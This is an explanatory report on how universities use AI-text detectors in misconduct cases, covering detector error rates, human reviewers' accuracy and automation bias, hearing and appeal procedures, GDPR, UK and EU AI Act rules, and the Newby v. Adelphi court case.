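| Flag from an equally good, independent detector | 40 | 99% |

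In this example, a negative result from the second detector would be more informative than a second flag, because it would lower the probability to 47%. A marker who tries two detectors and reports only the one that flagged the essay therefore withholds the more important result.

There is good evidence that text detectors can share mistakes. In Liang's 2023 experiment, all seven detectors wrongly flagged 18 of the 91 essays by non-native speakers, as Schnell notes. If the errors had been independent, an average false positive rate of 61.3% would have produced about three such essays at most. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which estimates how much of the web AI had written, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) decided that the commercial detector Pangram 4 could not count as an independent reading because its errors were too closely tied to those of Pangram's open model.

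Requiring agreement between detectors that make different mistakes can considerably reduce false positives. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images on 4,000 pictures. The false positive rate was 20.7% when a flag from any one of three detectors was enough, and 1.7% when two had to agree. The improvement looks larger because accepting a flag from any detector is a very lenient standard. Requiring agreement also means missing more AI images. On a smaller set, the two most dissimilar detectors produced no false positives when both had to flag an image, but they caught only 15 of 200 AI images. A university can't assume that two text detectors are as different as these image detectors were.

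Other kinds of evidence can also share a cause. A student's limited English may lead to predictable prose that some detectors flag, halting answers in the viva, and a misunderstood remark that is recorded as an admission. If one innocent cause explains all three pieces of evidence, multiplying their separate likelihood ratios would greatly overstate the case against the student.

Nobody has measured these ratios for real vivas or draft histories, so a panel can't calculate its verdict this way. It can still roughly judge how much more often each new piece of evidence would turn up among flagged students who broke the rules than among flagged students who didn't. If the evidence would be about equally common in both groups, it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

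### The hearing, the reasons and the appeal

The OIA says that a university should always hold a hearing or meeting if the allegations or possible consequences are serious, or if there are facts to decide. A student who denies using a chatbot is disputing a fact, so most contested AI cases should have one. The university should give the student the panel members' names and all the papers the panel will read in advance. The OIA's *Straightforward language* adds that the university should clearly explain the burden and standard of proof. Otherwise, a student may think they have to prove their innocence and spend the meeting apologising for missing drafts.

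If the student doesn't attend, the panel still has to consider the evidence without treating the absence as a sign of guilt, as Awdry advises. Some disabled students will need a different format or more time. The OIA thinks a brief written record is enough for most hearings, but recommends considering a full transcript or recording when there is a significant dispute about the facts. In the case of the synonyms, if the OIA had seen only the university's summary, it would have had the student's word against an apparent admission.

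A panel's written reasons should address the student's strongest point. If the panel rejects a version history, for example, it should explain that the history begins with a complete essay and shows only small corrections afterwards. "The panel was not persuaded" doesn't tell the student what was wrong with the evidence. Writing the reasons down can also help the panel notice, while it can still change its mind, that its case is weak because it has no evidence beyond the detector's score.

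The panel should give separate reasons for the penalty. The OIA recommends that it start with the mildest penalty and explain why each one would be insufficient until it reaches the one it chooses. Penalties can vary widely. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* lists 14 cases in 2024/25, of which the university found 12 proven. Of those 12 students, one received an informal reprimand, three got zero for the whole academic year, and one was expelled.

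The OIA asks for appeals to be handled by a member of staff who had no part in any earlier stage. The university may choose a full rehearing or a more limited review, but it should tell the student which to expect and on what grounds they can appeal. In the Grammarly case, the university dismissed the appeal because "the grounds had not been met". Someone new who had read the file properly could have noticed that nobody had shown the student the evidence before the viva. Correcting that inside the university would have been much quicker than waiting for the ombudsman or, as in *Newby v. Adelphi University*, a court.

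When an appeal fails, the university should send a letter within 28 days that explains the decision and the right to complain to the OIA. The OIA's usual remedy in these cases was to recommend that the university reconsider the allegation. The university did so for the autistic student, whose internal appeal had failed, and decided that there had been no misconduct.

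## How much does a human reviewer improve the decision?

A lecturer who reviews a flagged essay can improve the decision by recognising AI writing herself or by noticing that the detector has made a mistake. She may be able to do one without the other. Even if she can't tell AI prose from human prose, she can still reject a false flag after reading the student's drafts. But a lecturer who can tell the difference may set aside her own judgment once she has seen the detector's score.

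### Can people recognise AI writing?

In early studies, teachers could not reliably tell AI-written essays from pupils' work. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, gave 89 trainee teachers four English essays, two by school pupils and two by ChatGPT, and told them that half came from a computer program. The trainees called 45% of the ChatGPT essays AI-written, but also 46% of the pupils' essays, so their judgments did not distinguish between the two. They still reported an average confidence of about 77%. In a second experiment, 200 experienced teachers couldn't identify AI essays either, although there were some signs that they judged more accurately.

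Markers do even worse when they aren't looking for AI. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) describe submitting 63 GPT-4 answers to online psychology exams at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023, using accounts for invented students. They barely edited the text, and the markers didn't know about the experiment. The markers raised concerns of any kind about only four of the 63 answers and mentioned AI in two. The experiment could measure only how much AI work the markers missed, since nobody knew which real students had also used a chatbot.

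Some people are much better than others at recognizing AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge whether non-fiction articles were written by a human or by AI. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a chatbot wrote the other half using the same titles. In the first batch of 60, four freelancers who didn't use chatbots for writing identified 57% of the AI articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI. Five who often used chatbots for writing and editing identified 93% of the AI articles and mistook about 4% of the human ones, without any training or feedback.

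These five then judged another 240 articles, including some that a chatbot had paraphrased or rewritten to sound more human. By majority vote, they missed one of the study's 150 AI articles and mistook none of the 150 human ones for AI. That result is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 2%.

A university can't assume that its own heavy chatbot users are this good. Russell and colleagues noticed one outstanding reader among their first five recruits and then looked for four more with a similar background, so the group isn't a random sample. Individual readers also made mistakes that didn't show in the majority vote. One reader wrongly accused 30% of the human authors in one batch. Another caught only 17% of the articles by a newer model, o1-pro, and none when the articles were rewritten to sound human.

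The difference between readers matters a great deal to a flagged student. In the earlier example, a flag from the better detector gave an essay an 82% probability of being AI-written. If one of the inexperienced freelancers had also read the essay, her agreement would raise the probability to 83% and her disagreement would lower it to 80%, so her review would add very little. For an average member of the experienced group, the figures would be 99% and 25%. This calculation assumes that the reader's mistakes are independent of the detector's, which is optimistic because both respond to style.

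University staff tested in 2026 performed somewhere between these two groups. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 application essays each, about half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. In a random pair of one AI essay and one human essay, the officers' ratings would mark the AI essay as the more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When an officer thought an essay was more likely AI than human, GPTZero had also labelled it AI-written in 68% of cases. If only 10% of the essays had been AI-written, officers with the same skill would have been correct in about 19% of such suspicions. These figures are approximate because GPTZero's labels are not proof of authorship.

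The officers' suspicions probably affected real applicants. After adjusting for quality, the researchers found that officers gave lower ratings to essays they thought were AI-written. In the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission compared with similar applicants, although the office didn't run a detector or investigate anyone. Some of the suspected applicants had presumably written their own essays, and they never had a chance to say so.

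Expertise in a subject doesn't seem to be enough to reliably tell AI writing from human writing. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists each read 60 abstracts, 15 by the original researchers and 45 by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They recognised 49% of the AI abstracts and wrongly suspected 38% of the human ones. They did worst on Claude's abstracts, recognising 40% of them.

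### Why the results differ so much

Inexperienced readers often look for the wrong things. The weaker freelancers in the study by Russell and colleagues treated unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, although a careful student's essay may have both. They also expected people to write more grammatically than chatbots. The experienced readers knew that people make more grammatical mistakes. They recognized particular words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings.

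Casual experience with chatbots may not teach reviewers to recognize AI-written text. Waltzer, Cox and Heyman (2023) showed 69 high school teachers pairs of essays, one written by a student and the other by ChatGPT. The teachers identified the ChatGPT essay 70% of the time, and neither their experience with ChatGPT nor their confidence predicted their accuracy. They had particular difficulty when the student's essay was well written.

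Readers improve when they find out whether they were right. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and told a randomly chosen group the answer after each pair. That group became more accurate and better at knowing when to be unsure, according to the preprint *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025). Lecturers seldom get such feedback. If a suspected student denies using AI, the lecturer may never learn the truth, so years of marking may increase her confidence without improving her accuracy.

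Accuracy also depends on the task. Picking out the AI-written essay from a pair is easier than judging a single essay, because the reader knows that exactly one of the two is AI-written. Readers do better if they know that AI might be involved. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 studies, describes a small experiment on conversations in which people who had been told that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't been told.

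Most of these experiments compare purely human text with purely AI text, but a disputed essay may well be a mixture, and a panel often needs to determine how much AI was involved. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, people judged texts with five degrees of AI involvement, from none through light and heavy editing to complete generation. They were right only 19% of the time.

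Reviewers become less accurate as they tire. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people judging news articles improved over their first 15 to 20 judgements, but after about 30 their accuracy fell and they became increasingly inclined to call any article fake. A lecturer marking 80 essays could easily do the same, which would put the students whose essays are read last at greater risk of a false accusation.

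Ramos concludes that people in general can't reliably recognise AI content. Only two of the 24 results on text in his review were clearly better than chance. However, he calculated the margin of error from the number of readers in each study and ignored how many texts each reader judged. Two people who rated personal statements for a physical therapy course were right 97% and 99% of the time, yet his method can't distinguish even them from people who were guessing. The review is good evidence that the average reader is poor at recognising AI text, but it doesn't rule out that some readers are good at it.

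### Do reviewers correct the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead a reviewer to make an error of commission, such as upholding a false flag despite a convincing set of drafts, or an error of omission, such as overlooking an obviously suspicious essay because the detector didn't flag it. A related problem is anchoring, in which people who see a number before making an estimate usually end up too close to that number, whether or not it came from a machine.

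Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested both effects on 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher graded a pupil's exercise after seeing a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, already marked right or wrong. The suggested grade was always wrong, because the exercise had either four correct answers, which deserved an 8, or one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system.

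When the pupil deserved an 8 and the suggested grade was 5, the teachers' grades were off by 1.4 points on average if they thought a colleague had made the suggestion, and by 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After statistical adjustments, the error was 22% larger with the AI label. When the pupil deserved a 2, the label made no clear difference. The teachers therefore corrected an overly harsh suggestion less when they thought it came from an AI. This is worrying for misconduct cases because a detection tool's flag is a harsh suggestion.

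Most of the error also occurred when the suggested grade was labelled as human, so anchoring may matter more than any special respect for machines. But every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment can't show how they would have graded without one. The task was also unusually easy, because the answers were already marked. A reviewer of a disputed essay has no correct answers to check against, which could make her more dependent on the detector or more careful.

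People who check automated matches can give the system's output too much weight. In 2012 the psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues changed the order of the candidates on lists from an automated fingerprint search and gave the lists to 23 examiners as part of their normal work. The examiners made more false identifications near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study of live face recognition in London in which police judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they were.

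Warning people about AI errors seems to help somewhat. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants warned about AI mistakes said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 82% of the others. But both groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. A line at the top of a detector's report saying that the score may be inaccurate therefore probably won't help universities much.

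Reviewers can also be too suspicious of machines, or react badly to the idea that one was involved. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which people rated identical German thesis texts lower when they were labelled as AI, even if the label was wrong. A marker who investigates a flag and clears the student may therefore still give the essay a lower mark because of the flag. It would be safer to grade the essay before opening the report.

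### Can human review make a bad tool look acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some only restrict decisions made solely by a machine, so an official who approves every output would satisfy them. Others require the official to have discretion or make a "meaningful" contribution. Green objects to all of them on the grounds that most of the evidence suggests people are bad at recognising when an algorithm is wrong.

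His second objection follows from the first. An agency that wants to use a tool it knows makes mistakes can reassure critics by promising that a person will always have the final say. If that person rarely catches the mistakes, the tool does nearly as much harm as it would alone, but critics have less reason to object. When a serious error comes to light, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame the official who approved the result.

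Universities are open to the same criticism. A policy against relying only on a detector's score can reassure a committee that the detector is safe to buy, while a lecturer who can't check the score takes the blame for a false accusation. Even when a review clears an innocent student, the student has already spent weeks worrying.

The best reply to Green is that some reviewers do catch errors. Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored the risk to each child. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores. The staff had heard the caller's allegations and could look at the family's records, so they knew things that weren't in the score.

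Misconduct cases differ from many of Green's examples. A judge using a risk score has to predict whether a defendant will commit a crime, which no document can settle in advance. A misconduct panel has to decide what already happened, and the student may have a version history that shows it. Green's evidence therefore counts most against reviews in which someone only rereads the essay and looks at the score, and much less against those in which the reviewer collects new evidence and has the authority to act on it. The hearing boards at Washington State University used that authority when instructors offered only a detector's result.

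Even so, Green is right that the institution using an algorithm should have to prove that human review works. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it justify the decision in writing, with evidence that people can actually oversee the algorithm, and submit the justification for public review and approval. A full public process would be impractical for most universities, but before paying for a detector, they could at least ask for evidence that their reviewers catch false flags.

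### Designing the review

Reviewers could also follow Grundy's advice to markers and write down their concerns before they see the AI report. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) recommends holding back an AI system's decision until the end to reduce automation bias and anchoring. In a misconduct case, a reviewer who receives only flagged essays already knows what the detector found. An administrator can prevent this by adding some unflagged essays from the same assignment and removing the names.

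Forensic examiners have developed this idea further in a method called sequential unmasking. An examiner who has already seen a suspect's clear fingerprint may start to find its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. She therefore examines the crime-scene print and writes down the features she will rely on before she sees the suspect's. In stricter versions, she may revise her notes afterwards only within limits and must record every change. She also shouldn't learn irrelevant facts, such as that the suspect has confessed.

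A university could adapt the method like this:

1. The reviewer reads the essay and the assignment's rules, and writes down any concerns and how serious she thinks they are.
2. She looks at the drafts, the version history and any supervised work by the same student, and notes which concerns remain.
3. She opens the detector's report and notes whether it changes her view.
4. She hears the student's response to all of this and then decides.

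The student responds last because they need to see the report first. The reviewer keeps her earlier notes even if she changes her mind. If she thought the essay was probably genuine until step 3 and then found misconduct, anyone handling an appeal can see that her finding depended on the score. A drawback of this order is that the reviewer has to ask for drafts from some students whom the detector didn't flag. Otherwise, the requests at step 2 would reveal which essays it flagged.

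The university should require written reasons for upholding a flag as well as for rejecting one. If only rejections require an explanation, a busy reviewer will find it easier to agree with the detector.

A second reviewer is useful only if she doesn't know what the first one decided. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings. An automated search had listed his fingerprint among 20 possible matches for a print from the case, and an examiner declared it a match. Two more FBI examiners then confirmed the match, knowing what their colleague had concluded. Spanish police later traced the print from the case to another man.

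A second reviewer can prevent many wrongful findings by judging independently of the first. If two reviewers each wrongly uphold 20% of false flags and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both uphold only 4%. If the second follows the first, the figure stays at 20%. But if both must agree, more cheating will be missed. If each upholds 90% of the correct flags, and their mistakes are again unrelated, both will uphold only 81%.

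### What an overturn rate shows

A university that wants to know whether its reviewers help will probably start with the overturn rate, the share of flags that they reject. Although this rate is simple to collect, it is easy to misinterpret.

In the earlier example, the tool flagged 98 essays, of which 80 were AI-written and 18 were human-written. The table compares a reviewer who agrees with every flag, one who decides by coin toss, and a careful one who rejects 15 of the 18 false flags but also 8 of the 80 correct ones.

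| Reviewer | AI essays upheld | Human essays upheld | Overturn rate | Share of upheld flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with every flag | 80 | 18 | 0% | 82% |
| Tosses a coin | 40 | 9 | 50% | 82% |
| Careful | 72 | 3 | 23% | 96% |

With the first reviewer, all 18 innocent students lose their cases, as they would have if the university had acted on the flags automatically. The only difference is that they each get a letter saying that a person looked at the evidence. The coin-tosser has the highest overturn rate, but she clears 40 guilty students as well as nine innocent ones, so an upheld flag is no more likely to be correct than before. The careful reviewer improves the decision because she rejects 83% of the false flags but only 10% of the correct ones.

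A good reviewer may also have a low overturn rate because few of the flags are wrong. If the detector's false positive rate were 0.1% instead of 2%, it would flag about one human essay along with the 80 AI-written ones. A perfect reviewer would then reject one flag in 81, an overturn rate of about 1%. With a false positive rate of 9%, the detector would flag 81 human essays, and a perfect reviewer would reject half of the flags. An overturn rate of 1% would then mean that the reviewer had upheld nearly all of the false flags. The rate will also be low if markers have already dropped the weakest cases before the reviewer sees them.

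To interpret the rate, a university needs some cases where it knows the answer. It could take essays that students wrote under supervision, with their permission, attach a false flag to each and mix them into the reviewer's cases, much as Scarfe and colleagues added AI answers to a real exam. It should include some chatbot essays too, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects every flag would get a perfect score. The test needs to be fairly large, since a reviewer who correctly rejects all 20 false flags might still uphold as many as one in seven in the long run. The test also covers only the reading of the essay, so the university would have to check separately how the reviewer handles drafts and interviews. For instance, a second reviewer could decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's conclusions.

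## What does the law require of human review?

European data protection law restricts decisions made effectively without human involvement, whatever software is used. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the particular uses of AI it lists as high-risk. The United States has no national equivalent of either law.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must have safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

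A university can't easily argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to essays, because in 2017 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held that a trainee accountant's exam answers were his personal data. It is harder to settle when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation could have a clerk approve every output and claim that a person had made the decisions. European data protection authorities rejected that argument in guidance from 2018. They said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

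The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, went further. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about it, SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough description of its method, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The lender couldn't have explained the score either, because lenders generally don't have that information.

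The court solved this by treating the score itself as the decision. Article 22 has three conditions, and the court went through them in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability about someone.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring was automated, so it met this condition.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The score did, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

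SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law provided one, according to the law firm Michalsons.

The second condition is surprising because the court looked only at how SCHUFA produced the score, not at what the bank's staff did with it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that bank staff could have taken part in every decision without changing the result, because they followed the score almost every time. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, stresses that this depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same score might not count as a decision if the lender gave it little weight.

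### A panel that nearly always follows the detector

Suppose a university panel finds against 95 of the 98 flagged students in the earlier example, where 18 of the flagged essays were human-written. Even if the three students it cleared were all innocent, the panel has upheld 15 of the 18 false flags. If the files contain little besides the detector's reports, a court could easily conclude that the panel draws strongly on the score. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score would then be an automated decision, even though academics sit on the panel.

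A high rate of agreement isn't enough to show that a panel merely deferred to the detector, since even a careful panel will uphold nearly every flag if the detector is rarely wrong. A court would have to ask what the panel did when other evidence contradicted the score, and whether the panel's written reasons would support the finding without the detector's report.

The university could reply that SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, each of which could say the other was responsible. A university that hires a company to check essays on its behalf is normally responsible for the whole process, so the student knows whom to ask and there is less need to treat the score as a separate decision. This distinction is reasonable but may not help the university much. The university probably knows as little about how the detector works as a bank knows about how a credit score is calculated. It would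 also still have to show that its panel's involvement was more than token, which depends on much the same facts.

If Article 22 applies, a university would probably struggle to rely on its exceptions. An automated decision is hardly necessary for the student's contract when the university already has a panel that could decide properly. Consent is doubtful if a student who refuses can't submit the essay. The remaining exception requires a specific national law with its own safeguards. Schools have a further problem because, according to the GDPR's introductory recitals, which guide its interpretation, such decisions should not concern a child.

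The student would also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on this right in a case about someone who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the company must explain, in an intelligible way, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. If the company claims that this information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A detection report that gives only a percentage and some highlighted sentences would probably not be enough.

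The GDPR doesn't cover police investigating crimes, but a separate EU directive from 2016 has a similar rule for them. It bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives the person at least the right to human intervention.

### The UK's more permissive rule

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under these articles, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

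Parliament didn't define "meaningful", but it required anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, but the profiling factor supports a similar conclusion, that a panel's involvement is harder to call meaningful the more its finding comes from the score.

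The larger change concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The old rule prohibited them unless an exception applied, but the new one allows most of them as long as the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone, so an automated decision based on a face check in an online exam would be much harder to justify than one based on an essay.

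Under these articles alone, a British university could let a text detector decide misconduct cases and offer human review afterwards. But it would be ignoring the OIA's guidance on evidence, which is now clearly a stronger protection for students in England and Wales than the articles are.

The 2025 Act made similar changes for the police. They can leave out some of the safeguards if, for example, telling the suspect would obstruct an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

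### Which detectors does the AI Act cover?

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed, and on deployers, which use them. Most of these duties concern high-risk systems, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify. Under education, it includes AI "for monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests". Under law enforcement, it includes AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence while investigating or prosecuting a crime. Deepfake detection software seems to fit the second description, although legislators dropped the original proposal's separate entry for it.

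A detector that a university runs on coursework probably doesn't operate "during tests". The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of examples for people applying the Act, treats software that watches students in an exam as high-risk. It excludes from that entry software that checks homework for plagiarism against a database, because students produced the work unsupervised and nobody is monitoring them live. The page doesn't mention AI-text detectors, but both reasons also apply to an essay written at home.

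These examples are not definitive. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy, 2026) reports that the draft guidelines were open for consultation until 23 June 2026. Even final guidelines would not bind the courts.

Exam answers are a harder case. Suppose students type their answers in a supervised exam and the university runs the answers through a detector that evening. Any cheating would have happened during the test but been detected afterwards. The Act's wording can be read to cover this, but the Commission's emphasis on live monitoring suggests that it doesn't. Take-home exams are even less clear, because they are tests that students write unsupervised.

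One could argue that coursework detectors fall under a different entry, for AI that evaluates learning outcomes. The Commission gives the example of software that proposes grades for assignments. A detector's flag can affect a grade, but the detector estimates who wrote the text rather than what the student has learned. The argument would be stronger for a product that graded essays and automatically took marks off for suspected AI writing.

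If coursework detectors do fall outside the Act's high-risk list, that is rather odd, because a student can lose their degree over a false flag on a dissertation as well as over one from an exam camera. The student accused over a dissertation may also have less chance of showing what happened.

The Act also exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a human supervisor notices a student behaving suspiciously in an online test and uses an AI system to confirm or reject the suspicion. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission would exempt this system because it improves the result of "a previously completed human activity".

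That is hard to accept, because the supervisor has only begun to suspect something, and the university may well decide whether to open an investigation based on the report. The exemption also does not cover systems that profile people, and evaluating someone's typing for signs of cheating looks very much like profiling. The Commission rules out the exemption on that ground for software that assigns pupils to schools.

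| Use of the detector | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Text detector on coursework | Probably not high-risk |
| Text detector on answers from a supervised exam | Unclear |
| Live monitoring of an exam | High-risk |
| AI check on a supervisor's suspicion | Exempt in the Commission's examples, but doubtful |
| Police search for a face in a database | High-risk |
| Police software that checks whether a video is genuine | Probably high-risk |

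Since February 2025, the Act has banned schools and universities from using AI to infer students' emotions from their faces or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Exam software therefore can't flag a student for looking nervous.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. This is a modest aim, because warnings about AI errors helped people only a little in the experiments. The Act also does not specify how many false flags an overseer must catch, which was Green's main complaint about such rules.

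Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A university wouldn't comply if it gave exam flags to a junior administrator who isn't allowed to dismiss them. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must also tell those people that it is using the system.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for face recognition. When a system identifies someone by searching a database, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Mayfield fingerprint case showed why separate verification matters, but the Act doesn't expressly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's view. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from the rule where it would be disproportionate, so it may not apply where a mistake is most serious.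 The rule doesn't cover checks that an exam candidate is who they claim to be, since these compare one face with one record.

Article 26 adds that police who search recorded images may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of the search. An arrest would presumably count. But the Act doesn't specify how much other evidence the police need, or whether it must be independent of the match. An officer who looks at the suspect's photograph and agrees with the software might claim to have met the requirement.

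Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, if a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly and adversely affects someone, that person can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that aren't solely automated. A student could use it if a panel punished them partly because of an exam-monitoring flag, but probably not for a flagged essay if coursework detectors aren't high-risk.

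### When the duties begin

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main ones, including those in Articles 14 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

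Article 86 has not been postponed, so on paper the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that makes a system high-risk has been postponed. A student who asked for an explanation now would probably hear that no system is legally high-risk yet.

If a provider put a system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private university could therefore keep using an unchanged older exam-monitoring product indefinitely, while a public university, if it counts as a public authority, would have until 2030.

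The Act's duty on staff understanding of AI covers every AI system, including a detector for coursework. It originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who use AI understand it sufficiently. Since the amendments, organisations only have to take measures to support that understanding. For a university, this could mean teaching markers what a false positive rate is, but the law doesn't prescribe any particular training.

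For now, then, an EU student who believes that software decided their case has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### The United States

American students have no general right to human review of an automated decision. Public universities must give students due process under the Constitution, which broadly means telling them what they are accused of and giving them a chance to respond. Private universities are mostly bound by the promises in their handbooks and contracts. Neither protection is specific to automated decisions, so a student has to show that the procedure was unfair or broke the university's own rules.

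A few states have gone further for face recognition. Washington's 2020 law requires "meaningful human review" when a state or local agency uses face recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including decisions about education enrolment and criminal justice. The reviewers need training and the authority to alter the decision. Colorado adopted a very similar law in 2022. Both states also forbid police to treat a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Neither law applies to text detectors.

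California's privacy regulator has written the most detailed American definition of human involvement, in rules that businesses must follow from January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that uses the software for a significant decision without such a reviewer must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Significant decisions include suspension and expulsion. However, the rules cover only fairly large for-profit businesses and companies that handle a lot of personal data, so they don't protect students at the University of California or at a non-profit university such as Stanford.

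## What have courts done when students challenged a finding?

When a student challenges a finding, an American court usually asks whether the university acted fairly and reasonably, not whether the student used a chatbot. The result therefore depends largely on how the university handled the case and which rules it had promised to follow.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, who has autism, enrolled in August 2024 at Adelphi, a private university in New York State, and joined its support programme for students like him. A tutor from the programme helped him with an essay for a world civilisation course. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay zero, and Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. On 20 November Oelze met Newby and then reported him for using Grammarly's generative AI. According to Oelze, Newby said that he had used Grammarly but that AI had not written the essay.

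Newby objected in writing the same day. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and he reported that both showed a 0% chance of AI writing. On 3 December Michael Lacombe, the academic integrity officer, notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had 30 days to attend a workshop on plagiarism, or the university would block his registration.

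The next day, Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to review the file and decide for itself, but that the system apparently treated students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. Lacombe's notice attributed the finding to Oelze, while Oelze had thought Lacombe's office would make it, so it isn't clear that anyone had weighed the evidence before the notice went out. Newby appealed on Oelze's advice. Lacombe denied the appeal two days later, writing that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence and reasoning sufficient.

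Newby sued in July 2025. New York judges give private universities broad discretion over discipline and annul a decision only if it is arbitrary or if the university hasn't substantially followed its own rules. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Marber (2026), found both. In her view, Oelze's email weakened the charge so much that the finding had no valid basis. Adelphi's Code of Conduct also promised Newby an adviser of his choice, but the university had not let him consult one. Lacombe had not considered the two contrary detector results, although the code required findings to rest on a preponderance of the relevant information. And because Lacombe had decided the appeal against his own determination, the right to appeal meant very little.

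The email is probably the weakest of these grounds, because Oelze criticised the procedure in it but didn't write that he had changed his mind about the essay. The missing adviser and the circular appeal would have been failings whether or not the student wrote the essay.

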